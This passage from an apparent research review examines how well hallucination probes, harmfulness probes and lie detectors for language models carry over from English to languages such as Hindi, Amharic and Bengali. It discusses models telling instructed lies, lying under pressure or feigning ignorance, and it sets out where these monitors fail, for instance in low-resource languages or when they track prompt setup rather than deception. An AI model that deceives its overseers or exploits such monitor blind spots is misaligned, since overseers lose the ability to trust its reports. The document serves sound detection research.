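| "Kingstown" in Hindi script | "Kingstown" in Latin script | 0 | hallucinated |
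| "Kingstown" in Hindi script | Correct five-word Hindi sentence containing it | 0.33 | hallucinated |
| "12 March 1998" | "14 March 1998" | 0.67 | faithful |

An answer that contains the entire reference passes only if it is at most three times as long, so a correct sentence usually fails when the reference is a single word. Singh's prompt asked for short answers, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested the same versions of Llama and Mistral in English, reports that they often ignored such instructions.

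Punctuation can also lower this score. The standard English version removes only ASCII punctuation, which does not include the vertical bar (।) that ends a Hindi sentence, so a correct one-word answer with that bar attached would score 0. *MLQA* (2019), a reading-comprehension test in seven languages, changed the score to remove punctuation in all scripts for this reason.

Answers in English may be a bigger problem. Singh instructed the models in English even when the passage was in Hindi. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), Marchisio, Ko and colleagues measured how often models reply to Hindi prompts entirely in Hindi. Llama 3.1 70B did so 100% of the time, Mixtral 8x7B 71% and Mistral Large 19%. If the small Mistral behaves like the large one, many of its correct answers would have scored 0 because they were in English. This explanation is less likely for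 Qwen. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 10.2% of harmful Hindi requests in another language, so the small version would have to do this far more often to explain a faithful rate of 3.3%.

If Mistral answered mostly in English, the few answers that passed would be mainly those with no words to translate, such as years. A probe could then score close to 100 just by detecting questions that ask for a number, before the model had answered and perhaps even at layer 2.

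Singh expects labelling mistakes to affect all three languages similarly. This seems unlikely, because an English answer can match an English reference but not a Hindi one.

Some of the answers were surely wrong. Human raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral 1 point out of 5 for its Hindi responses, compared with 4.85 for Llama 3 70B. But we have good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B can read Hindi. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) tested the same model on questions about Wikipedia articles, with two worked examples to show what an answer should look like. Its average F1 was 65.9% in Hindi and 71.4% in English. An average of 65.9% requires at least 32% of the answers to reach 0.5, and the real share was probably much higher. The questions differ from Singh's, but a gap of 5.5 points between the languages is hard to reconcile with a fall from 86% to 24%. The form of the answers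 probably accounts for much of Llama's fall. The question is still open for Mistral, and counting its answers in Latin script would do much to settle it.

### Translated answers in French, Bangla and Amharic

Alvi and colleagues avoided the shortage of true answers by giving the models existing answers. Their detector, MultiHaluDet, computes summary statistics of the activations at 32 layers, such as the average and spread, and combines them with next-token probabilities. A small neural network and six other classifiers turn these into a score. The table gives the detector's AUROC for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B.

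| Language | HaluEval: Mistral | HaluEval: Llama 2 | TriviaQA: Mistral | TriviaQA: Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| French | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Bangla | 89.1 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Amharic | 78.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 73.4 |

HaluEval pairs each true answer with a false one that ChatGPT wrote to sound plausible. For the TriviaQA questions, the researchers took the reference answers as true and collected false ones from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then translated the questions and answers, and each answer kept the true or false label it had in English. The researchers checked 100 translations per language in each dataset and found 96% accurate. They read the Bangla translations directly but checked the French and Amharic ones by translating them back into English, which can hide mistakes that the second translation corrects.

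The paper does not say which languages the classifiers were trained on. It describes the detector as transferring to other languages "without language-specific fine-tuning", but this phrase may refer only to the language models, which are frozen throughout. Singh describes the study as testing generalization from English, but the methods section describes combining all four languages into one collection and using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

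If the training data were English only, 78.5 in Amharic would be an impressive zero-shot result. If the researchers pooled the languages and assigned answers to the five parts at random, almost every test answer would have a translation in the training data, since the chance that its other three versions all land in the same fifth is (1/5)³, or 0.8%. The detector could then score well partly by recognizing answers it had already seen in another language. Without knowing which arrangement the researchers used, we can't treat these scores as evidence of zero-shot transfer.

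A more basic problem is that Mistral and Llama 2 did not write any of these answers. The scores measure how well the detector separates two kinds of text while a model reads them, and a model might process its own mistakes differently. Translation also keeps the share of true answers at one half in every language. If Mistral wrote its own answers in Amharic, it might get very few of these questions right, and it would make errors that no English answer contains, such as misreading an Amharic word in the question.

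Translation also preserves clues that have little to do with truth. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than true ones. A long English answer will usually still be long in Bangla. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found that the false answers also share more wording with the source text, both in HaluEval's question-answering data and in its dialogues, where the example in the MultiHaluDet paper comes from. In the TriviaQA data, all the true answers are reference answers and all the false ones were written by the chatbot Gemma, so classifiers could do well by learning to recognize how Gemma writes.

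*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on HaluEval, where it scored 96 with prepared answers and 62 with answers the model wrote itself. The drop might be smaller for MultiHaluDet, which processes one answer at a time, whereas the original prompts in *PARALLAX* contained the true and the false answer together. The experiment was in English only.

Length can't explain all of MultiHaluDet's results, because the length clue should remain after translation into Amharic, where the scores are much lower. The signal may really be weaker in Amharic, as Alvi and colleagues believe. But their method also cuts each text at a fixed number of tokens, and Amharic needs far more tokens than English, so some Amharic answers may have lost their endings.

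### What a convincing test would need

The test text should come from people who write in Hinglish themselves. Singh tried to get natural Hinglish but could not access it, and calls testing on it the most important next step. Natural Hinglish is less regular than synthetic Hinglish because people switch languages at unpredictable points and spell Hindi words in Latin letters in several ways. A probe that works on text with a few dictionary substitutions may not work on natural Hinglish.

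The model being tested should write the answers itself, in the language being tested. *CHORD* (2026) shows how to do this with HaluEval by giving models the passage and question but not the prepared false answer, which the researchers use only for grading. Researchers could do the same with translated passages and questions. Bilingual graders should then decide whether each answer is supported, whatever its script or length. All versions of a question should also be kept together, in either the training data or the test data.

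A test needs enough of both true and false answers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 90 has a standard error of about 5 points if the test includes 17 true answers and many false ones. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 110 true answers. At the rate Singh measured for Mistral in Hindi, collecting that many would require about 14,500 questions, so choosing easier questions would make more sense.

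Finally, the detector has to beat a classifier that knows only the length and script of each answer. In the English experiments of *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone averaged an AUROC of 69 for Mistral, compared with 73 for semantic entropy. Researchers can also compare answers of similar length, as in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), where an English detector scored between 95 and 98 in each of four length groups. For Hinglish, they could similarly calculate the AUROC separately for answers in Hindi script and answers in Latin script. If Singh's probes still scored above 90 within each group, script could not explain their success.

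## Is the signal lost or only the threshold wrong? Evidence from harmfulness probes

A harmfulness probe works like a hallucination probe but detects harmful requests instead of false answers. Two studies from 2026, both on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, used such probes to find out why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues argue that the activations still separate harmful from harmless requests but the scores are lower, whereas Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the separation itself breaks down and that this was missed because the test was too easy. When a hallucination probe fails in Amharic, the same question determines whether a new threshold would be enough to fix it.

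### Harmful requests with lower scores

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. They gave the models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, using Google Translate for the translations. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Gemma's rate fell from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones, and Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals had no visible connection with harm.

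To build the probe, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of the request, separately for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A new request's score is h·v, the sum of its activations h weighted by the direction v. This direction came from all ten high-resource languages together, not from English alone, which may have helped it work in new languages.

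The AUROC was above 85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above the chance level of 50. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate. In those cases the activations contained information about harm that often did not lead to a refusal.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages also had lower scores on average. If scores for harmless requests had fallen equally, only the threshold would be wrong, but the paper mainly describes a fall for harmful requests. That would bring the two groups' scores closer together, so the signal may have weakened as well as shifted.

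### What a new threshold can repair

Aziz and colleagues then kept the direction fixed and chose a new threshold for each low-resource language, using a few labelled requests in that language. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests were often enough to improve classification. Using the same examples to estimate a new direction usually worked less well, which makes sense because that requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

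A constructed example shows when so few labels can be enough. Suppose harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(4,1). The best threshold, 2, misclassifies about 2% of requests. A threshold halfway between one random harmless example and one random harmful example misclassifies about 5% on average. Now suppose the harmful scores follow N(1,1), which gives an AUROC of 76. A threshold set the same way is still nearly optimal, with an average error of 34%, but even the best threshold misclassifies 31%. Resetting the threshold takes few labels in both cases, but it only solves the problem if the two groups' scores are far apart.

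A detector with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier in English and found an AUROC of 94. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the classifier caught only 30% of the harmful ones.

Aziz and colleagues also tried to restore refusals. Their method uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When its classifier flags a request, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Because the researchers also retrained the classifier with the new examples, these results don't isolate the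 effect of resetting the threshold.

The local examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, the method reduced the difference between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points, whereas adding them raised it to 41.5.

The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of such requests, but the model answered anyway. The gap between flagging and refusing was widest for Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests and the model refused 32%. A hallucination detector avoids this second kind of failure if a person or another program, rather than the model, acts on its flag.

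### When harmless requests look harmful

The harmful requests in this experiment came from collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer found that AdvBench requests end with a full stop while Alpaca instructions typically do not, so punctuation alone separates the two almost perfectly. Translation would often preserve this clue. Such clues probably don't explain everything Aziz and colleagues found, because adding their direction to the activations restored many refusals, and a direction that encoded only punctuation would be unlikely to do that.

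Easy negatives are harmless requests that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, while hard negatives are harmless requests written to look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 hard negatives in English, such as questions about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) or building a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, for instance by replacing the Python process with a person.

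Balani and Panda trained one English probe on 200 AdvBench and 250 Alpaca requests, and another on the 450 XSTest requests. They tested each probe on translations of its own requests into nine languages. The next table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. It also gives a translation score, chrF, which measures how closely the XSTest requests match the original English after translation into each language and back. Identical text scores 100.

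| Language | Translation score | Qwen: easy | Qwen: hard | Aya: easy | Aya: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| French | 72.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Spanish | 76.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
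| Telugu | 68.6 | 99.8 | 79.1 | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 99.1 | 78.6 | 98.3 | 76.7 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 97.7 | 56.1 | 91.2 | 54.7 |

With easy negatives, the English probe works in nearly every language. With hard negatives, Qwen's AUROC falls by an average of 1.7 points in the high-resource languages (French, Spanish and Mandarin), 4.2 in the mid-resource ones (Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi) and 27.6 in the low-resource ones. Aya shows the same pattern, with average drops of 0.8, 1.9 and 25.1 points. In Amharic, Qwen's AUROC falls from 97.7 to 56.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.6 to 60.1, which includes the 50 expected from random guessing.

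The two conditions use different harmful requests, and each has its own probe and layer, although Balani and Panda write that the conditions differ only in how much the wording reveals the answer. For Qwen, the easy probe uses layer 13 of 28 and the hard one layer 23, because those layers gave the best results in English. Xiao and colleagues' probes transferred less well in the later layers of the same model, so some of the drop may come from the choice of layer. Testing both probes at every layer would show how much.

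Balani and Panda also tested the probes on translations of the same English requests used to train them. With 3,584 activations and only 450 examples, a linear probe can memorize its training data, so it might recognize the same request in French. This could inflate the scores in languages that the model represents much like English. It also makes the Amharic result look worse, since the probe performed close to guessing despite the same advantage.

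### Translation, tokenization and only nine languages

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. If the translator loses the word that distinguishes a Python process from a person, the label is wrong and no probe can recover the distinction. Amharic has both the lowest translation score and the largest drop. However, Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have translation scores of about 68, and their drops on Qwen are 20.8, 3.9 and 1.9 points.

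Balani and Panda also found that, after accounting for the translation score, the correlation between resource level and drop is 0.70 for Qwen and 0.71 for Aya. Their p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, do not allow for the extra variable, and the usual correction raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049. The result does not depend on Amharic, though, since repeating the calculation without it from the published figures raises the correlation for Qwen to about 0.86.

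Back-translation is a weak check for these requests because many rely on English figures of speech. One XSTest question is how to make one's wife explode with laughter. A word-for-word Telugu translation might describe a real explosion and still translate back into the original English. But a good translation might contain no dangerous word, and then the request would no longer be a hard negative. Native speakers would have to check the prompts or write new ones.

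Tokenization is another possible cause. Balani and Panda suggest that when a tokenizer splits words into many pieces, less of the harmfulness signal may reach the last token, where the probe reads it. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokenizer uses 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. Across the nine languages, this ratio correlates with the AUROC drop at 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya.

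Hindi doesn't fit this explanation on Qwen. It needs 5.34 tokens per word, slightly more than Amharic, but its AUROC drops by only 6.9 points. Hindi does fit the explanation on Aya, where it needs about half as many tokens as Amharic (3.93 against 8.06). Telugu needs the most tokens on both models, but its AUROC drops about half as much as Amharic's.

When Balani and Panda accounted for translation and tokenization together, the correlation between resource level and drop shrank to 0.28 for Qwen and 0.42 for Aya. Neither value is statistically significant, nor is the remaining correlation with tokenization, which is about 0.55 on both models. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resource level and tokenization, because tokenizers also tend to fit languages with little training text badly. *The Token Tax* (2025) has the same difficulty. It reports lower accuracy in languages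 that need more tokens for all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, but notes that the scarcity of training text probably accounts for part of the relationship.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) offers tentative evidence from a larger sample of 30 languages, in which it measured a direction associated with a model's usual assistant character. A language's share of web text still predicted the direction's strength after accounting for tokenization, but tokenization no longer predicted it after accounting for web share. Both factors helped predict how closely the direction matched the English one. These results may not carry over to harmfulness. A more direct test would train two models on the same text with different tokenizers and compare their probes.

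### Can both findings hold?

The two studies agree where their tests overlap. With easy negatives, Balani and Panda also found that harmful and harmless requests remain separable in Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues deny in their title that these are representation failures, but they conclude more cautiously that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. The signal could still be weak.

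Both findings would hold if, in Amharic, a model can tell that a request mentions something dangerous but not what the user wants to do with it. A new threshold would then help with blatantly harmful requests, but it could not separate them from legitimate questions on the same subjects. The detector would still have to either miss many harmful requests or block many harmless ones.

Something similar happens even in English. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. The AUROC fell from above 99 to between 70 and 86. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the probes had error rates of 23 to 33%, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. They rarely blocked harmless XSTest requests, which suggests that XSTest is easier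 than these pairs.

Yet training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it, so the activations contained the information and the original probes had measured the wrong thing. Balani and Panda trained their probes only in English, so an AUROC of 56 in Amharic shows only that the English direction fails there. The model may still represent the distinction, and training a probe on hard negatives in Amharic could test whether it does. Pooled training repaired much of a similar failure in Datta and colleagues' hallucination experiments.

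A third study gives some support to the idea of a different direction. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that native speakers had corrected. They measured how much of the English gap between average harmful and harmless activations remained along the English direction. Less than 10% of the gap remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model in their main comparison, and 27% remained for Swahili in Llama. In several combinations the value was negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones.

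These figures measure the distance between two averages rather than how much the scores overlap, so they can't be converted directly into an AUROC. If the English averages were 10 standard deviations apart, keeping 10% of the gap would still give an AUROC of 76. But a negative gap is hard to reconcile with the good rankings Aziz and colleagues report for Swahili and Amharic in similar models. The direction from ten languages may transfer better than one from English alone, and the two studies used different prompts and layers.

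### A hard-negative test for truthfulness

An equivalent test for truthfulness needs true and false answers that are as similar as possible in everything but their truth. Many English datasets don't meet this requirement. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that one widely used dataset contains obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that zebras move by flying.

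They built harder tests for Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. In one, they replaced the random falsehoods with false statements that were plausible to the model. Llama's probe at layer 16, trained on the original data, was right 74% of the time, down from 83% with the original falsehoods. In the other, they asked each model the same trivia question ten times and kept only questions that it answered correctly about half the time. Because the same question produces both true and false answers, a probe can't succeed by detecting which questions are hard, as the probes of Datta and colleagues may have done. The probes averaged 56 to 59% accuracy, close to guessing, and adjusting the threshold did not help.

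Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. A probe that barely works in English has little signal to lose in Amharic, so a comparison between languages should start with a model whose English probe passes the hard test.

Some of the test materials already exist in several languages. Ahmad and colleagues used true and false claims that differ only in the object, which is in the same position in every language. *SWORD* (2026) pairs a true statement with four distorted versions for each of 500 facts in eight languages, but it tests the models' own verdicts rather than probes. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) also matches short claims across languages. A test should also vary the wording of the claims, because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in presentation weaken the separation between true and false statements.

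These statements can't substitute for answers that the model writes itself. Researchers could repeat the second experiment of Servedio and colleagues in Amharic, with native speakers judging the answers, and compare an English-trained probe with an Amharic-trained one at the same layers. The main obstacle is finding enough questions, because a model that rarely answers correctly in Amharic will seldom give both a true and a false answer to the same question. Easier questions would help, as long as the comparison uses English questions that the model gets right equally often.

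## Lie detectors beyond English

Lie detectors look for cases where a model gives a false answer despite having the correct one. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a detector on English lies and tested it in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, where it scored every lie higher than every honest answer. Hallucination probes have transferred much less well on similar facts. But the lies in *Rift* were probably easy to recognize, and all four languages are high-resource. Lie detectors often fail even within English when the kind of lie changes, so a perfect score on one kind may not carry over to others.

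### What lie detectors learn from

Most lie detectors are linear probes, and they differ mainly in their training examples. The simplest examples are true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with the wrong country. The model only reads these statements, so the training data contains no examples of the model lying.

Probes trained this way tend to fail on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this by two directions in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while negation swaps the two sides along the other. A detector that used both directions was right about 94% of the time in 52 scenarios that gave a model a reason to lie. According to a summary of the paper, ordinary logistic regression was right 79% of the time. The relative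 importance of the two directions depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found them about equally important at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, but the direction unaffected by negation dominated in the middle layers.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which compares honest and dishonest instructions. It inserts the same true statement as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The last five tokens are ignored, so the probe's input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that completes the fact. Since the replies are identical, the probe can only learn what the instruction changes.

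Follow-up questions are a third source of evidence. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers, without using activations. The researchers trained it only on lies they had prompted GPT-3.5 to tell, but it also worked on other models and topics. Some newer detectors ask the model "Did you lie?" and apply a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

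To test a lie detector in Bengali, researchers have to translate the facts and decide whether the instruction to lie and the follow-up question should also be in Bengali.

### True and false statements in 16 languages

Bürger's team included German translations in its tests of the probe, but German is a high-resource language closely related to English. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the probe might fail on French text. One of the researchers agreed that the method needed tests under many more conditions.

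In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) covered more languages. They translated 1,496 English statements about the locations of cities into 15 other languages with Google Translate, then trained and tested a separate linear probe in each language. The five models came from the Qwen1.5 and Gemma families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy for the two largest models. Guessing would give about 50%.

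| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Hindi | Burmese | Tamil | Oriya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 99% | 99% | 93% | 76% | 76% | 81% | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 99% | 98% | 88% | 88% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 45% |

On the same statements in Tamil, the probe scored 70% with one model and 39% with the other, so the language alone does not determine whether a probe works. The amount of text available in the language does not determine it either, since Gemma's probe did better in Burmese than in Chinese.

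Qwen's 39% in Tamil is surprisingly low. With about 300 test statements, chance alone should rarely move the accuracy more than 6 points from 50%. The probe may have memorized city names instead of learning to distinguish true statements from false ones. Each city appears in two statements, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. If the true statement is in the training data, a probe that memorizes the city's name will also classify the false one as true, which would push its accuracy below 50%.

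Each of these probes was trained and tested in the same language, so a direction carried over from English cannot explain their failures. The signal may be absent, or the translations may have damaged it, particularly in city names. Other layers would probably not have helped much, since accuracy in the low-resource languages hardly improved with depth.

Li and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. In the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, on positive and negative opinions about hotels, the German and French probes had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the English one in most layers. For Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the similarity was typically below 0.3. The city statements showed a similar pattern. The low similarity doesn't establish that truth has a different direction in Tamil, because a probe that detects no signal still has weights, and they need not resemble the English ones.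 Applying the English probe to Tamil statements would have been more informative, but the study didn't include this test.

### A perfect score in four languages

*Rift* directly tested transfer between languages, using Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about capital cities. Nyoma converted the activations for each answer into 48 numbers, their similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts. A linear probe trained on these numbers in English had an AUROC of 100 in each of the other four languages. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones (about 73 tokens against 43), but adding filler to the honest prompts did not change the result.

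The experiment shows that a difference between instructed lies and honest answers can carry over from English to Russian and Chinese, despite the change of script. But the difference may have little to do with lying. In the paper's standard setup, which the language test also appears to use, a lie prompt starts a fiction game that treats a false statement as true, while an honest prompt only asks the question. A probe could then score 100 by detecting the game. Adding filler to the honest prompts would not rule this out, because it makes them longer without adding a game.

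Other results in the paper make this explanation plausible. When Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average AUROC within the same model family was 87. Adding the supposed lying direction to the model's activations led to incoherent fiction, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury, and none of eight attempts produced a believable lie. A fairer test would include fiction games in which the model answers truthfully.

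A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt could also show how easily the setup alone distinguishes lie prompts from honest ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this kind of baseline to English truth statements and found that it performed close to chance on most datasets. Such a classifier would probably do far better on Nyoma's English prompts, since the lie prompts describe a game and the honest ones don't. For the other languages, it would need a multilingual text representation in which a fiction game described in Russian is similar to one described in English.

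The perfect score is also weak evidence of what the model knew. In an earlier English experiment, Nyoma kept only facts that the same model answered correctly when asked directly and lied about in the game, which left 18 of 30. Nyoma describes no such check for the language test in Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German. If the probe detects the instruction to lie, it would score 100 even if the model knew none of the capitals.

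The paper also does not report the number of facts in the language test. Another of its experiments used 24. If the language test used the same number, ranking the lie above the honest answer for every fact would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 88%.

Capital cities in well-resourced languages are probably an easy case. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) located the layers that matter for recalling facts about cities and found them similar across languages. Blending the English and Dutch activations for "capital of Canada" also did not reduce accuracy much. Yet the hallucination probes that Datta and colleagues trained in English lost much of their signal on capitals in other languages. Those probes had to separate right from wrong answers to the same kind of question, without an instruction to lie that could indicate which answers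 were wrong.

Finally, the AUROC leaves open whether a threshold set in English would work in the other four languages.

### Failures within English

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes detect falsehoods or merely the prompts that produce them. They asked three models about basic facts, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count the role's false answers as lies because the assistant normally gives the correct answer, although role-play is not an obvious case of deception.

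In the first version of the test, every false answer follows a role prompt and every true answer follows the normal prompt. In the second, both answers follow the role prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. In a separate test, the true answer disobeys a formatting instruction. For example, the model is told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of four probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

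| Training examples | Different prompts | Same role prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 89.9 | 88.5 | 10.5 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 86.2 | 43.8 | 17.0 |
| "Did you lie?" after an answer | 90.1 | 32.8 | 14.1 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 98.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

All four probes appear to work well when the prompts differ. When the role prompt is the same, two do worse than guessing. In the formatting test, three rank almost every true answer as more suspect than the false one. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that these probes partly track obedience.

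Their own probe, in the last row, avoids the problem because its training data includes examples where following the prompt means giving a false answer. It may still have weaknesses that these tests don't cover. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 17 when both answers followed the role prompt.

A probe's performance also depends on the kind of lie. Natarajan's team took a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its AUROC was 98.4 on lies in a game of persuasion and 37.4 on lies under pressure about facts the model knew. Training with an instruction about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 69.7. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instruction explained 71% of the variation in performance,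 and the choice among three layers explained 3%. Translating an instruction into Bengali also changes its wording, so researchers should try several translations, because a poor result with only one might reflect that translation more than the language.

Sometimes a model lies by claiming not to know something. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines such denials in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. On questions about hazardous subjects, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 12. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the answers well, but it caught none of the lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

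Lie detection also depends on where the lie appears in the conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on true and false statements. The probes worked on short conversations that ended in a lie, but worked poorly when more conversation followed the lie, unless the researchers added a closing request to look for lies. The researchers centered the activations separately for each type of conversation, so they tested only the probes' direction.

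Access to more of a model's layers may not solve these problems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on Liars' Bench and tested them on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. More access did not always improve the results, but larger detectors did.

Lie detectors can fail in many ways even within English, so a fair comparison between languages needs the same kind of lie, in the same position, with equivalent instructions.

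### Which languages are missing

Readers may not notice how much of this evidence comes from English. The limitations that von Klinski and colleagues list include short conversations and models of at most 70 billion parameters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens mention small models, simple lies and the centering of activations. Neither paper lists language as a limitation, although the examples in both are in English.

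A single search of the main preprint archive for papers from 2025 onward found no test of a lie or deception detector in a low-resource language. Such tests may exist in older papers, papers published only elsewhere, or papers that use different terms.

Two studies go beyond English, but neither tests whether a detector can catch a model's own lies. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested how truthfully 12 open models answer questions in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. A wrong answer in this test may be an honest mistake rather than a lie. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) had language models look for deception in English and German texts. The overall patterns were similar in both languages, but prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning often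 caused many more false alarms in German. Detecting a model's own lies is a different task, because whether a statement is a lie depends on the information the model has.

### Known in English but not in Bengali

A false answer is a lie only if the model has the correct answer, and a model may have it in one language but not in another. In the Irion County example, the Llama model named Mertzon in English but a different place in Bengali.

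Suppose a Bengali prompt rewards this model for misleading the user, and it answers "Ozona", another town in Texas. Whether that counts as a lie depends on the language researchers use to check the model's belief. Under one rule, they ask five times in English without pressure, get "Mertzon" every time, and label the Bengali answer a lie. Under another rule, they run the same check in Bengali, the language of the answer. If the model answers "Ozona" every time, the original answer matches its belief in Bengali and is not a lie. If it names five different towns, it has no stable belief and the original answer gets no label.

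When checked in Bengali, the model could also name a third town, such as San Angelo, every time. Its answer under pressure would then contradict its belief, but that belief would be wrong. Al Zami and colleagues define a lie as asserting something the model believes to be false, which would include this case, but a definition that requires the model to have the correct answer would not. The procedure of von Klinski and colleagues would discard the question because the model's normal answer is incorrect.

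The choice of rule can change a detector's measured performance. In a constructed example, a model gives 100 false answers in Bengali under pressure.

| Correct answer without pressure | False answers under pressure | Label if checked in English | Label if checked in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both languages | 30 | lie | lie |
| Only in English | 50 | lie | not a lie |
| In neither language | 20 | not a lie | not a lie |

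The 100 answers include 80 lies under the English rule and 30 under the Bengali rule. A detector that flags exactly the 30 answers in the first row catches every lie under the Bengali rule but only 37.5% under the English rule. A detector that only recognizes the pressure in the prompt flags all 100 answers. It catches every lie under both rules, but 20 of its flags are wrong under the English rule and 70 are wrong under the Bengali rule.

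Ahmad and colleagues take the claims a model judges correctly in English and calculate the share it also judges correctly in another language. This share shows how far the two rules can diverge. For the 100 questions in this example, it is 30 out of 80, again 37.5%. If it were 100%, every answer that counted as a lie under the English rule would also count as one under the Bengali rule.

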